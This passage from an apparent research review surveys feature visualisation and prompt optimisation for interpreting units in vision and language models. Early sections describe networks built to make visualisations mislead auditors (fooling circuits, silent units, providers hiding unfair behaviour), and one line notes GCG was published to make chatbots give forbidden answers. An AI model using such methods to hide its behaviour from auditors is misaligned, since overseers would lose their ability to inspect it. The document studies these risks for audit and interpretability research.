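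Nanfack and colleagues found one trace of the manipulation. When they kept only the 30 per cent of connections that mattered most to a channel, the channel's original image largely came back. They then devised another attack that changes which connections appear to matter, but it worked less well when applied to several channels at once.

### What a built network proves

These networks are existence proofs in the same sense as an optimised input, except that the thing found is a network. Write $S(g)$ for the statement that some unit in network $g$ has an optimised image unrelated to its behaviour on natural images. The constructions establish

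$$\exists g : S(g)$$

and so refute the claim that a visualisation must reflect normal behaviour. They do not give a value for

$$P_{g \sim T}[S(g)]$$

where $T$ is the population of networks that ordinary training produces. As with an optimised input, the researchers selected these networks for the result, so finding them is no guide to how common it is. A weaker claim, that optimised images are usually a fair guide to what units do, is untouched.

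Geirhos and colleagues present their constructions as a proof of concept and leave open how often such cases occur. They argue that counterexamples need not be contrived, since very simple functions are enough for their theorems. Even so, training may rarely produce such functions. The fooling circuit looks especially unlikely to arise by accident, because it needs a detector for synthetic images, which ordinary training does not reward. Something like a silent unit is easier to imagine, because the training data hardly constrain what a unit does at activations that no photograph reaches, so an unplanned pattern could dominate there. This is a reason to examine ordinary networks, as the paper does in a separate check.

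### Audits of a model that the developer controls

How often ordinary training produces misleading networks matters much less if the developer has something to hide, because a developer who can choose the network needs only one that misleads, and these papers explain how to make it. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who uses feature visualisation. If the start-up could produce a harmless picture whether or not the model was faulty, the picture should not change the regulator's estimate of the odds that it is faulty. They conclude that the method is unreliable for audits by anyone who did not train the model. This is true when the picture is reassuring, but an alarming picture would still be worth following up, since a developer rarely has a reason to plant one.

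An auditor can make the deception harder by comparing the network with its published design, which should expose a fooling circuit or silent units, at least when the architecture is standard. Changing the search is less dependable. The silent units still gave the planted picture when the search began from a photograph instead of noise, and the fooling circuit's classifier was just as accurate after the researchers switched off the random transformations. A network that Bareeva and colleagues had manipulated to give false pictures under one kind of visualisation also gave them under MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave.

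Fairness audits face a related problem. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company that passes with one model and then deploys another, which agrees with the first only on the samples the auditor inspected. Examining the first model's units would not reveal the switch. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the provider label a large set of cases without knowing which of them the auditor will use. A provider hiding unfair treatment would then have to falsify many more answers, which makes the manipulation easier to detect.

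## Do synthesised images predict responses to natural ones?

Most developers have no reason to make a network produce false images. An optimised image is then useful in practice if someone who has seen it can predict how the unit responds to photographs. The first experiment to measure this for units inside a network came more than ten years after the first images of this kind.

### Choosing between two photographs

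In the basic experiment, a participant sees two photographs and must choose the one that activates a unit more strongly. Reference images on the same screen show what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared two kinds of reference image for channels of Inception-V1. Some were synthesised using the search described in *Feature Visualization*. Others were photographs with especially high or low activations, taken from ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train the network. Guessing would have been correct 50 per cent of the time.

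In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The result surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

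A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, the scores were 72 per cent for synthetic references and 91 per cent for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, the format many papers use to present a unit, the scores were 65 per cent for synthetic references and 73 per cent for photographs. Participants who knew this kind of network did no better than the others. In the first experiment, scores were about the same for random channels as for channels chosen because their pictures looked clear. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published pictures are more informative than most.

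So synthetic images contain information about how units respond to photographs, though less than other photographs do. But both scores depend heavily on the choice of test photographs. Borowski and colleagues took them from the two extremes of each channel's activations to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. When one photograph activates a channel about as strongly as any in the collection and the other hardly activates it, even a vague idea of what the channel responds to is enough to tell them apart.

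Extreme test photographs may also give photographic references an advantage over synthetic ones, since the photographic references and the test photographs then come from the top of the same ranking. The researchers reply that explanations of a network mainly concern its behaviour on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right test. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't show what the participants learned. Someone who notices grass in the references and in one of the test photographs can answer correctly even if the channel responds only to the animal standing on the grass.

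People can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they scored 60.0 per cent on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on units from a vision transformer, apparently because they could reject the test photograph that looked like the weakly activating references. Part of the 82 and 92 per cent scores may therefore come from knowing what activates a channel only weakly. The participants who saw a single strongly activating image could not use elimination, and photographs still had an eight-point advantage.

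### Covering part of a photograph

If optimisation separates causes from correlates, as *Feature Visualization* claims, people who have seen images optimised for a unit should be better at predicting how it responds when part of a photograph is covered. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

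Five groups of 50 online participants took the test, four with different kinds of reference and one with none. The group with no references scored 60 per cent, and the group with synthetic images scored 68 per cent. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. The differences among the four kinds of reference were not significant. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

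Simple rules that ignore the unit do nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible is correct 63 per cent of the time, and so is choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less contrast. Nine optimised images therefore added about five percentage points to what a person could achieve without knowing anything about the unit.

The squares were too coarse to test this well. A square that hides a dog's eye also hides the fur around it, so correctly learning that a unit responds to fur and not to eyes would often not have helped a participant. Optimised images could still separate causes on a finer scale than this experiment measured. But the claim that they separate causes was a main argument for preferring them to photographs, and participants given optimised images did not clearly do better on this task than those given photographs.

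### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. With photographic references, participants scored about 80 per cent on every network. They scored lower with synthetic references on every network tested with them. The researchers made no synthetic references for vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more helpful than those from the ordinary version, as earlier work had predicted, but photographs were still far more helpful.

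The researchers then made the test photographs slightly less extreme for two of the networks, taking them from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, with a similar change at the lower end. The references stayed the same. Scores with photographic references dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic references fell close to chance. They had planned harder levels, at the 95th and 85th percentiles, but did not try synthetic references there because the scores were already so low.

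The activations of a unit formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They therefore showed no sign that the unit behaves differently at its extremes, which would have meant that the references and the test photographs illustrated two separate behaviours.

This result matters most for claims about what a unit typically does. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs do. If people who have seen the synthetic images can barely recognise such a photograph, they can hardly use those images to predict how the unit responds to the other 99 per cent. Photographs from the top of the ranking have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Probing the Probes* (2025) repeats Fong and Vedaldi's 2018 recommendation to show images from several levels of activation so that the extremes do not dominate.

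People can also predict some units much better than others, and Geirhos and colleagues found a possible reason in the scores for 84 units of Inception-V1. They started a search from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. People predicted a unit better when the direction changed less in the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). This fits the case of a linear unit, which is the easiest kind to read from its optimised image and has a gradient that never changes direction. But the evidence is thin, because the relation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure, of how far the whole search departed from a straight line, had no relation to the scores.

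### Newer ways of making the images

These experiments mostly tested one way of making images, and later methods may do better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, used the covered-photograph task with 174 people and units from the output layers of three networks. MACO's images helped significantly more than the older method's. The older images gave no significant advantage over having no references, although they had given a small one in the 2021 experiment.

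Further tests in the same paper suggest that maximising activation conflicts with making the image look natural. MACO adds random noise to the image and crops it at each step. Without the noise and cropping, the class score of the finished images rose from about 5 to 11.7, but they were less like photographs by the paper's measures.

VITAL replaces maximisation with matching the activations that reference photographs produce. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well its images fitted the name of their class, to rate how well images for hidden units fitted photographs that strongly activate those units, and to describe images in their own words. VITAL did better than MACO on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most informative, since participants did not know the intended class. The ratings for hidden units are harder to interpret, because VITAL is designed to produce images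 that match strongly activating photographs. A good match does not show that a person could predict a unit's responses to new photographs.

People's confidence that they understand a feature can be misleading too. Colin and colleagues showed people a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where in each photograph a feature was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, or described the feature and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet those features were the hardest to locate, with a score of 71 compared with 86 for the best network and 50 for chance.

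Görgün and colleagues also ran a prediction test with 42 people, using the covered-photograph task and units from ResNet-50:

| Images shown | Output units, % correct | Hidden units, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95.24 |
| MACO | 92.86 | 88.89 |
| Older wave-based search | 90.48 | 87.30 |

DeepInversion, which makes images only for classes, also scored 100 per cent on the output units. The percentages fit 42 answers per method for output units and 126 for hidden units. If those are the totals, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on output units and eight on hidden units. All the scores, including those for the older search, are far above the 68 per cent from 2021, so this test was probably easier. It covered only four output units and nine hidden ones.

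The most important comparison for VITAL would be with the reference photographs, since a researcher who has them could simply show them to people. Görgün and colleagues reported prediction scores only for synthesised images, so it remains unclear whether turning the photographs into a new picture helps people more than seeing the photographs themselves.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes an evaluation that could test this for sparse autoencoder latents. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, replaces the human participants and predicts which of two images activates a latent more, for 5,000 pairs per dataset and network. In one condition it receives the photographs that activate the latent most. In another it also receives reconstructions of those photographs with the latent amplified or suppressed. Any difference in accuracy between the two conditions would measure how much the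 synthesised images help, although the images that help a language model may differ from those that help a person.

### Two routes to the same score

Synthetic images may help less because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built a fooling circuit in which photographs and synthetic images reach the same unit by separate routes, and they also tested whether something similar happens in an unaltered Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer, each of which is known to stand for one class. They reasoned that if an optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

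To compare two images at a given layer, they computed the rank correlation of the activations, which depends only on their order. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same class ($s^{\mathrm{same}}$), pairs of photographs from different classes ($s^{\mathrm{diff}}$), and pairs made up of an optimised image and a photograph of its class ($s^{\mathrm{vis}}$). They then put the last figure on a scale set by the other two:

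$$r = \frac{s^{\mathrm{vis}} - s^{\mathrm{diff}}}{s^{\mathrm{same}} - s^{\mathrm{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of unrelated things are. If the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, for example, $r$ would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

The researchers sampled ten classes, with ten optimised images for each, because comparing every photograph with every other would have taken about 1,800 years. Through the first two thirds of the network, $r$ stayed near zero. In many of these layers, the activations for an optimised image of a cat were no more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

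They also checked whether any unfamiliar image would give this result. One set of new photographs showed the same classes but was harder for networks to classify, and another showed only objects outside the 1,000 classes. In both sets, photographs of the same kind of object were much more similar to one another than optimised images were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Being somewhat unlike the training data is therefore not enough to explain the near-zero values, though optimised images may differ from that data much more than either set does.

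Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. A defender of the method could reply that it does not matter how the early layers process an image. The last layer receives only the activations of the layer before it, so two images that produce the same activations there get the same class scores. An exaggerated picture of a bird might activate the units for beaks and feathers through unusual edges and textures, and still show correctly which features decide the class. If so, we would expect the rise in the last third of the network.

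The researchers' similarity measure also gives the reply some support. Their correlation covers every activation in a layer, more than 800,000 in the largest, so the many that hardly affect the class count as much as the few that determine it. It also compares layers position by position, so a picture with birds all over it will differ from a photograph with one bird in the middle, even if both activate the same channels.

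Exaggeration alone cannot explain the result, however, because rank correlation ignores the size of activations. An image that activated all the same units ten times as strongly would count as a perfect match. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that an optimised image may have different low-level features, but they object that the mismatch continues into layers where Olah and others have described units for more complex things, such as parts of objects. They add that even a high correlation in the late layers would not prove that the activations arose in the same way.

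The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. For this network and this way of making images, an optimised image is a poor guide to the intermediate steps the network uses to classify photographs. The image may still display the late features that decide the class, but the check can't establish whether it does, because it doesn't identify which activations the score depends on. A fairer test of the reply would repeat the comparison using only the units whose removal changes the class score.

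The route also depends on how the search begins and what it penalises. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

where $h$ gives the activations of a chosen hidden layer, usually an early one. The penalty grows as the network's internal response to the image departs from its response to the photograph. In a version of the same check, these images followed the route of natural photographs, and on average resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. Conventional optimised images did not follow that route, and without the penalty the new images became more like conventional ones.

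This success is partly built in, since the penalty directly rewards matching a photograph's internal activations. Such images can also mislead viewers about how the network responded to the original photograph. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the score for "school bus", the picture changed a great deal. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana, but the photograph strongly suppressed that score. The paper therefore recommends combining each image with a map of the areas that affected the unit's response to the original photograph. Geirhos and colleagues likewise treat passing their check as necessary for an image to be trustworthy, but do not claim that it is sufficient.

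### Optimised images in animal brains

Neuroscientists had argued about a similar problem in 2005, when *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing articles on how to study vision. Most knowledge of visual neurons came from simple artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings. In *A Natural Approach to Studying Vision*, Felsen and Dan doubted that these were enough. A neuron's response to a complicated scene is not the sum of its responses to the scene's simple parts, so they considered natural stimuli vital for learning how the brain handles natural scenes.

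Rust and Movshon took the other side in *In Praise of Artifice*. They agreed that a theory of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but thought such scenes were a poor tool for discovering what a neuron computes. Too many things vary together in a photograph for an experimenter to know which caused the response. *Feature Visualization* later raised the same objection to explaining a unit by the photographs that activate it most.

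Three teams showed optimised images to living animals in 2019. In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models*, Walker and colleagues recorded how neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice responded to natural images. They trained an artificial network to predict those responses, used it to optimise an image for each chosen neuron, and showed the images to the same mice. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the control stimuli. The images often contained patterns that are common in natural scenes and more complex than the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for this part of the brain.

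Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did something similar in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, recording from V4, a mid-level visual area, in macaques. Their synthesised images typically raised the activity of the targeted sites about 40 per cent above the highest level that natural images had produced.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, Ponce and colleagues synthesised images that strongly activate neurons, mainly in the inferotemporal cortex, which responds to objects and faces. They did this without a model of the neurons. An image generator turned codes into pictures, the team showed them to a macaque, and a genetic algorithm kept and recombined the codes whose pictures made a neuron fire most. The final pictures activated the neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Some looked like animals or people the monkey knew, and others did not resemble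 any nameable object.

In the mouse and V4 experiments, the search ran on a model and could have exploited its errors, producing images that the model wrongly predicted would excite the neuron. The recordings ruled this out for the images that worked. They show that real neurons can respond more strongly than expected from their responses to natural images, but not how often they do so when an animal looks around.

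Ponce and colleagues also found that the similarity of a new image to a neuron's evolved picture helped to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to that image. An optimised image can therefore be informative about inputs that the search never tried, as it was for the people who scored 82 per cent. However, the generator that Ponce and colleagues used had learned from photographs, which kept the pictures closer to natural images than an unconstrained search would have.

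Optimised images do not fit neatly on either side of the 2005 debate. They are artificial, but Walker and Bashivan used responses to natural images to design theirs. They are also poorly suited to the controlled comparisons that Rust and Movshon wanted, unless the experimenter then changes their properties one at a time. Researchers can judge the resulting explanation by how well it predicts responses to natural scenes, a test that both sides accepted.

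## Prompts optimised to activate features inside language models

Researchers also use activation maximisation on language models, optimising a prompt instead of a picture. Text is harder to optimise than an image because there are no meaningful intermediate points between words such as "green" and "red" for a search to pass through (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020, *What does BERT dream of?*).

Language models convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar words near one another. A search could adjust those numbers as it adjusts pixels, but the resulting embedding may be far from that of any real token. Bäuerle and Wexler therefore let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually forced the weight onto a single one. They started from one of the ten sentences in a large collection of text that most activated the chosen BERT neuron, so the search only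 had to improve on a good prompt. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the search could not reliably recover even its starting activation.

They looked for the reasons in individual runs. In one sentence, "hands" was the best word for a certain position, but it lost its weight while the tokens were still mixed. The search ended with three word fragments to choose from, none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another case, a neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings, so a gradient measured at one of those words gives little indication that "for" is nearby.

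### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods mostly keep to real tokens throughout. Many build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chatbots give forbidden answers, but the objective can equally be a neuron's activation. GCG represents the token at each position as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary: 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. The entries for absent tokens have gradients too, so a single gradient calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap. If $e_{i,b}$ is the entry for token $b$ at position $i$, replacing token $a$ with $b$ changes the activation by roughly

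$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

The program then repeats four steps:

1. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates.
2. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate and record the actual activation.
4. Keep the best candidate and compute new gradients.

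The estimate is crude because it assumes a small change, whereas a swap is a large one. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, checked which swaps raised the activation of sparse autoencoder latents. Successful swaps came almost equally from the top and the bottom of the shortlist, although those near the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. But a poor estimate affects only which swaps the search tries. The third step measures the activation exactly, so every prompt the search keeps is a sound existence proof.

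Prompts from GCG are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for improbable text and called their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens, with $C(x)$ in place of the penalty $R(x)$ used for images, it maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda\, C(x), \qquad C(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

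Here $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. $C(x)$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. Twelve-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues count a cross-entropy below 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

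The best weight $\lambda$ varies from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. At each step it makes 32 altered copies of each of eight prompts, and for each value of $\lambda$ it keeps the best of the 256. Every 30 steps it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape local maxima. Two prompts found for the same neuron illustrate the trade-off. One was readable, with a cross-entropy of 3.48 and an activation of 7.34. The other was garbled, with a cross-entropy of 8.16 and an activation of 10.16. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the garbled prompt scores higher, at 9.34 against 6.99, while at $\lambda = 1$ the readable one does, at 3.86 against 2.00.

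The most activating fluent prompt therefore depends on the cross-entropy limit the researcher sets for fluency. For one neuron in layer 7 of the model studied, the best prompt with a cross-entropy below 4.6 gave an activation of 0.22. A slightly less predictable prompt, with a cross-entropy of 4.7, gave 1.98.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They ran EPO on it 60 times, each time starting from a different random 12-token prompt. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. The settings were the same in every run, so these differences come from chance alone. A researcher who had only the least successful run would have a correct lower bound on the neuron's maximum activation, but it would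 be less than a quarter of the highest activation found across the 60 runs.

The prompts with high activations had an obvious theme:

| Part of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "example," after garbled text | 8.16 | 10.16 |
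| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple", a typo that people do make, but a researcher would have to search a lot of text to find it. Hardly anyone would write "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues think this prompt probably exploits a part of the network that responds to both "example" and "i.e.", so including both raises the activation further. They did not test this hypothesis by altering the network.

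At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimised prompts gave activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 most activating natural examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. Searching the dataset therefore underestimated how strongly the neuron can activate, even on fairly ordinary text.

The searches found almost no triggers other than phrases about examples that pushed the neuron's activation above 5. Many prompts unrelated to examples also produce activations up to that level, so calling this "the example neuron" on the basis of the table would describe its strongest responses accurately but not its middle range.

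The neuron's everyday role remains unknown. Phrases such as "for example" are common, and a readable prompt containing one reached 7.34, so the neuron surely responds to them in ordinary text. But Thompson and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary text takes it above 5. The 64 natural examples cannot show this, because they amount to about one for every eight million tokens scanned. If most of the neuron's activity on ordinary text lies below 5, its main contribution to the model's predictions may have little to do with examples. The description of the peak is also provisional because, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, a search can miss important kinds of prompt.

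Other neurons lack a clear theme even in the inputs that activate them most. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the optimised prompts again produced higher activations than the best natural example, which reached 4.6. The prompts contained words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items such as "2:", and the word "depending". The researchers could not work out what these had in common, and considered the prompts only slight evidence of what the neuron does.

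### Optimised prompts for sparse autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. If they succeed, a latent's peak should be a better guide to the rest of its range than a neuron's peak is. Cardoso and colleagues tested prompt searches on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their own method, ADAPT, first grows several groups of prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the prompts that activate the latent most. It then improves these prompts by swapping tokens, using gradients to guide some swaps and the model's probabilities to guide others. ADAPT keeps the groups separate so that one early success does not displace the others.

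Activations differ greatly in scale from one latent to another, so the researchers divided each result by the activation of the best natural example:

$$r = \frac{f(x^*)}{\max_{x \in \text{dataset}} f(x)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the search reached a higher activation than anything in the dataset. ADAPT had the highest average ratio, or tied for it, in every layer. It reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4 per cent of the latents and than EPO for 78.6 per cent. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged EPO, because EPO used its budget on variations of similar prompts while GCG improved six prompts independently.

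To measure the role of luck, the researchers ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt on each of 50 latents, most of them difficult. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20 of the natural maximum. If the best natural example gives an activation of 10, two runs from the same prompt can easily finish at 7 and 9. A ratio below 1 may therefore reflect an unlucky search rather than a real limit of the latent.

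Three raters, one of whom was an author of the paper, then judged prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the natural top examples). For GCG, ratings rose with the activation ratio (correlation 0.645), and the prompts that exceeded the natural maximum were overwhelmingly interpretable. ADAPT's prompts were rated significantly higher than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings.

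Prompts found by a search with no fluency penalty contained recognisable patterns, often surrounded by gibberish, which counts against treating every extreme input as an artefact. In image classifiers, an unconstrained search tends to produce something close to static. One reason for the difference may be that a prompt search can only combine real tokens, so it cannot build the equivalent of a pattern of pixels that no photograph contains.

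However, the ratings do not cover moderate activations. The raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top natural examples, and the highest score required a match with those examples. A high score therefore shows that the optimised peak agrees with the natural peak, but a latent that responded to something else at moderate activations could still have scored 5.

*ContextBench*, a set of tests by Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), shows more clearly how often searches beat natural text. The researchers compared outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 on 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. EPO reached a higher activation than the top natural examples for about 95 per cent of the latents. A variant that froze the most activating tokens and had a second model rewrite the others beat them for about 97 per cent. These figures may be slightly too high, because the limits on cross-entropy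 also removed about a fifth of the natural examples, perhaps including the strongest for some latents.

The advantage over natural sentences was also much smaller when the target was the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest activation at any one token. On the average, EPO's prompts beat natural sentences for 67 per cent of the latents, and the variant's prompts did so for only 50 per cent.

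Some of the prompts showed that descriptions of latents were mistaken. The natural top examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants found prompts naming famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. One such prompt is enough to refute the narrower description. Another latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, was misleading. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote prompts from the label and the natural examples, failed to activate this latent strongly, but the searches succeeded.

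A search may also meet its objective in a way the researcher did not intend. When Graham and colleagues asked for changes that would make "rash" the next word in a story about a healthcare plan, EPO added a mention of shingles, so that "rash" meant a skin complaint instead of "reckless". They argue that such shortcuts can still be informative. For example, a shortcut can show that a latent that supposedly tracks an idea responds mainly to certain spellings.

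For some purposes, a researcher only needs to show that a prompt exists. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses a fluent search to find prompts that steer a model away from unwanted personas. The prompts significantly reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a prompt can be useful even if it would rarely occur naturally, because whoever deploys the model can supply it every time. But the claim that it keeps working on ordinary questions is still a claim about frequency.

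### The same illusion with natural examples

Natural top examples are an imperfect safeguard against misleading optimised prompts. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that one BERT neuron's top sentences changed theme from one collection of text to another. They also showed how easily people see a theme where the unit has none. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 sets for random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons), and 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences.

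A clear theme among the top examples is poor evidence that a unit has a particular job, because the top examples for a randomly chosen direction usually share a theme too. Optimised prompts have the same weakness. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, and EPO found prompts that aligned the model's activations with these directions more closely than anything in 100 million tokens of natural text. When they kept only optimised prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the natural text produced slightly closer alignment.

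Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one subject form a cluster. The sentences furthest in any direction often come from the same cluster and resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so it has different clusters at its edge. In the collection of Quora questions, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top tens. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 per cent, so unusual sentences were not the whole cause.

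Deliberate deception is also possible, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their impossibility results extend to explanations based on the most activating dataset examples. Natural examples have the advantage of certainly occurring in the dataset. But selecting the highest activations, whether from a dataset or by a search, hides everything the unit does at lower activations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. They also sorted sentences from the whole range of a neuron's activation into five equal groups and counted how often certain words occurred in each. "Quick", for example, became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. In any single dataset, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four datasets. So some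 neurons are consistently related to particular words across datasets, but far fewer than one dataset would suggest.

### Sampling across the activation range

The remedy is to record a unit's activations on a named dataset, divide them into bands from weak to strong, and examine random examples from every band, along with some that do not activate the unit at all. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) divided the activations of each neuron in an image classifier into eight bands of equal width. The top bands for neuron 136 contained images related to snow, and lower bands contained images related to dogs. Methods that explained only the top activations missed the dogs. The higher bands also contained far fewer images, so such methods describe the range that the neuron reaches least often.

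A description that fits a neuron's strongest activations can be inaccurate for slightly weaker ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced an automatic method for labelling neurons in image classifiers. Its labels matched most of the images in the top 0.1 per cent of a neuron's activations, but images from the top 1 and 5 per cent often showed rather different things. Labels for simple properties such as colours remained more accurate. The neurons examined were the most interpretable in their layers, so labels for ordinary neurons may well be less accurate.

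Middling activations can also matter in practice. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that showed up in images with middling activations but not in the most activating ones. The researchers used such images to find examples that contradicted the bias, then trained the model further on those examples to improve its performance on the groups where it had performed poorly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) explains each band of a neuron's activations separately and reports that some activations are "unspecialized".

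Combining the bands gives an estimate that top examples alone cannot provide. Let $A$ be a pattern in the text, such as a phrase about examples, and let $B_1, \dots, B_{10}$ be ten bands that each contain a tenth of the inputs that activate the unit. Then

$$P(A \mid f > 0) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} P(A \mid B_j)$$

Suppose that $A$ occurs in 90 per cent of the inputs in the top band, 40 per cent in the next, and 5 per cent in each of the other eight. It then occurs in $(0.9 + 0.4 + 8 \times 0.05)/10$, or 17 per cent, of the inputs that activate the unit, although a reader of the top examples would have guessed 90 per cent. If the bands had equal width, the researcher would have to weight each one by its share of the inputs.

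Applying this method to prompts from EPO would not give the same kind of estimate. A researcher could stop the search at a moderate activation, or require more varied prompts, and might well discover new triggers. But the penalty on improbable text only makes each prompt more plausible, and does not make the search return different kinds of prompt in proportion to how often people write them.

Researchers now routinely sample the range of activations when they evaluate sparse autoencoders and similar tools. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a language model wrote an explanation of each latent from 40 examples, four from each of ten activation bands. The researchers then tested the explanation on 50 further examples spread over the same bands and 50 that did not activate the latent. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Explanations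 of their latents remained more accurate at low activations than explanations of sparse autoencoder latents.

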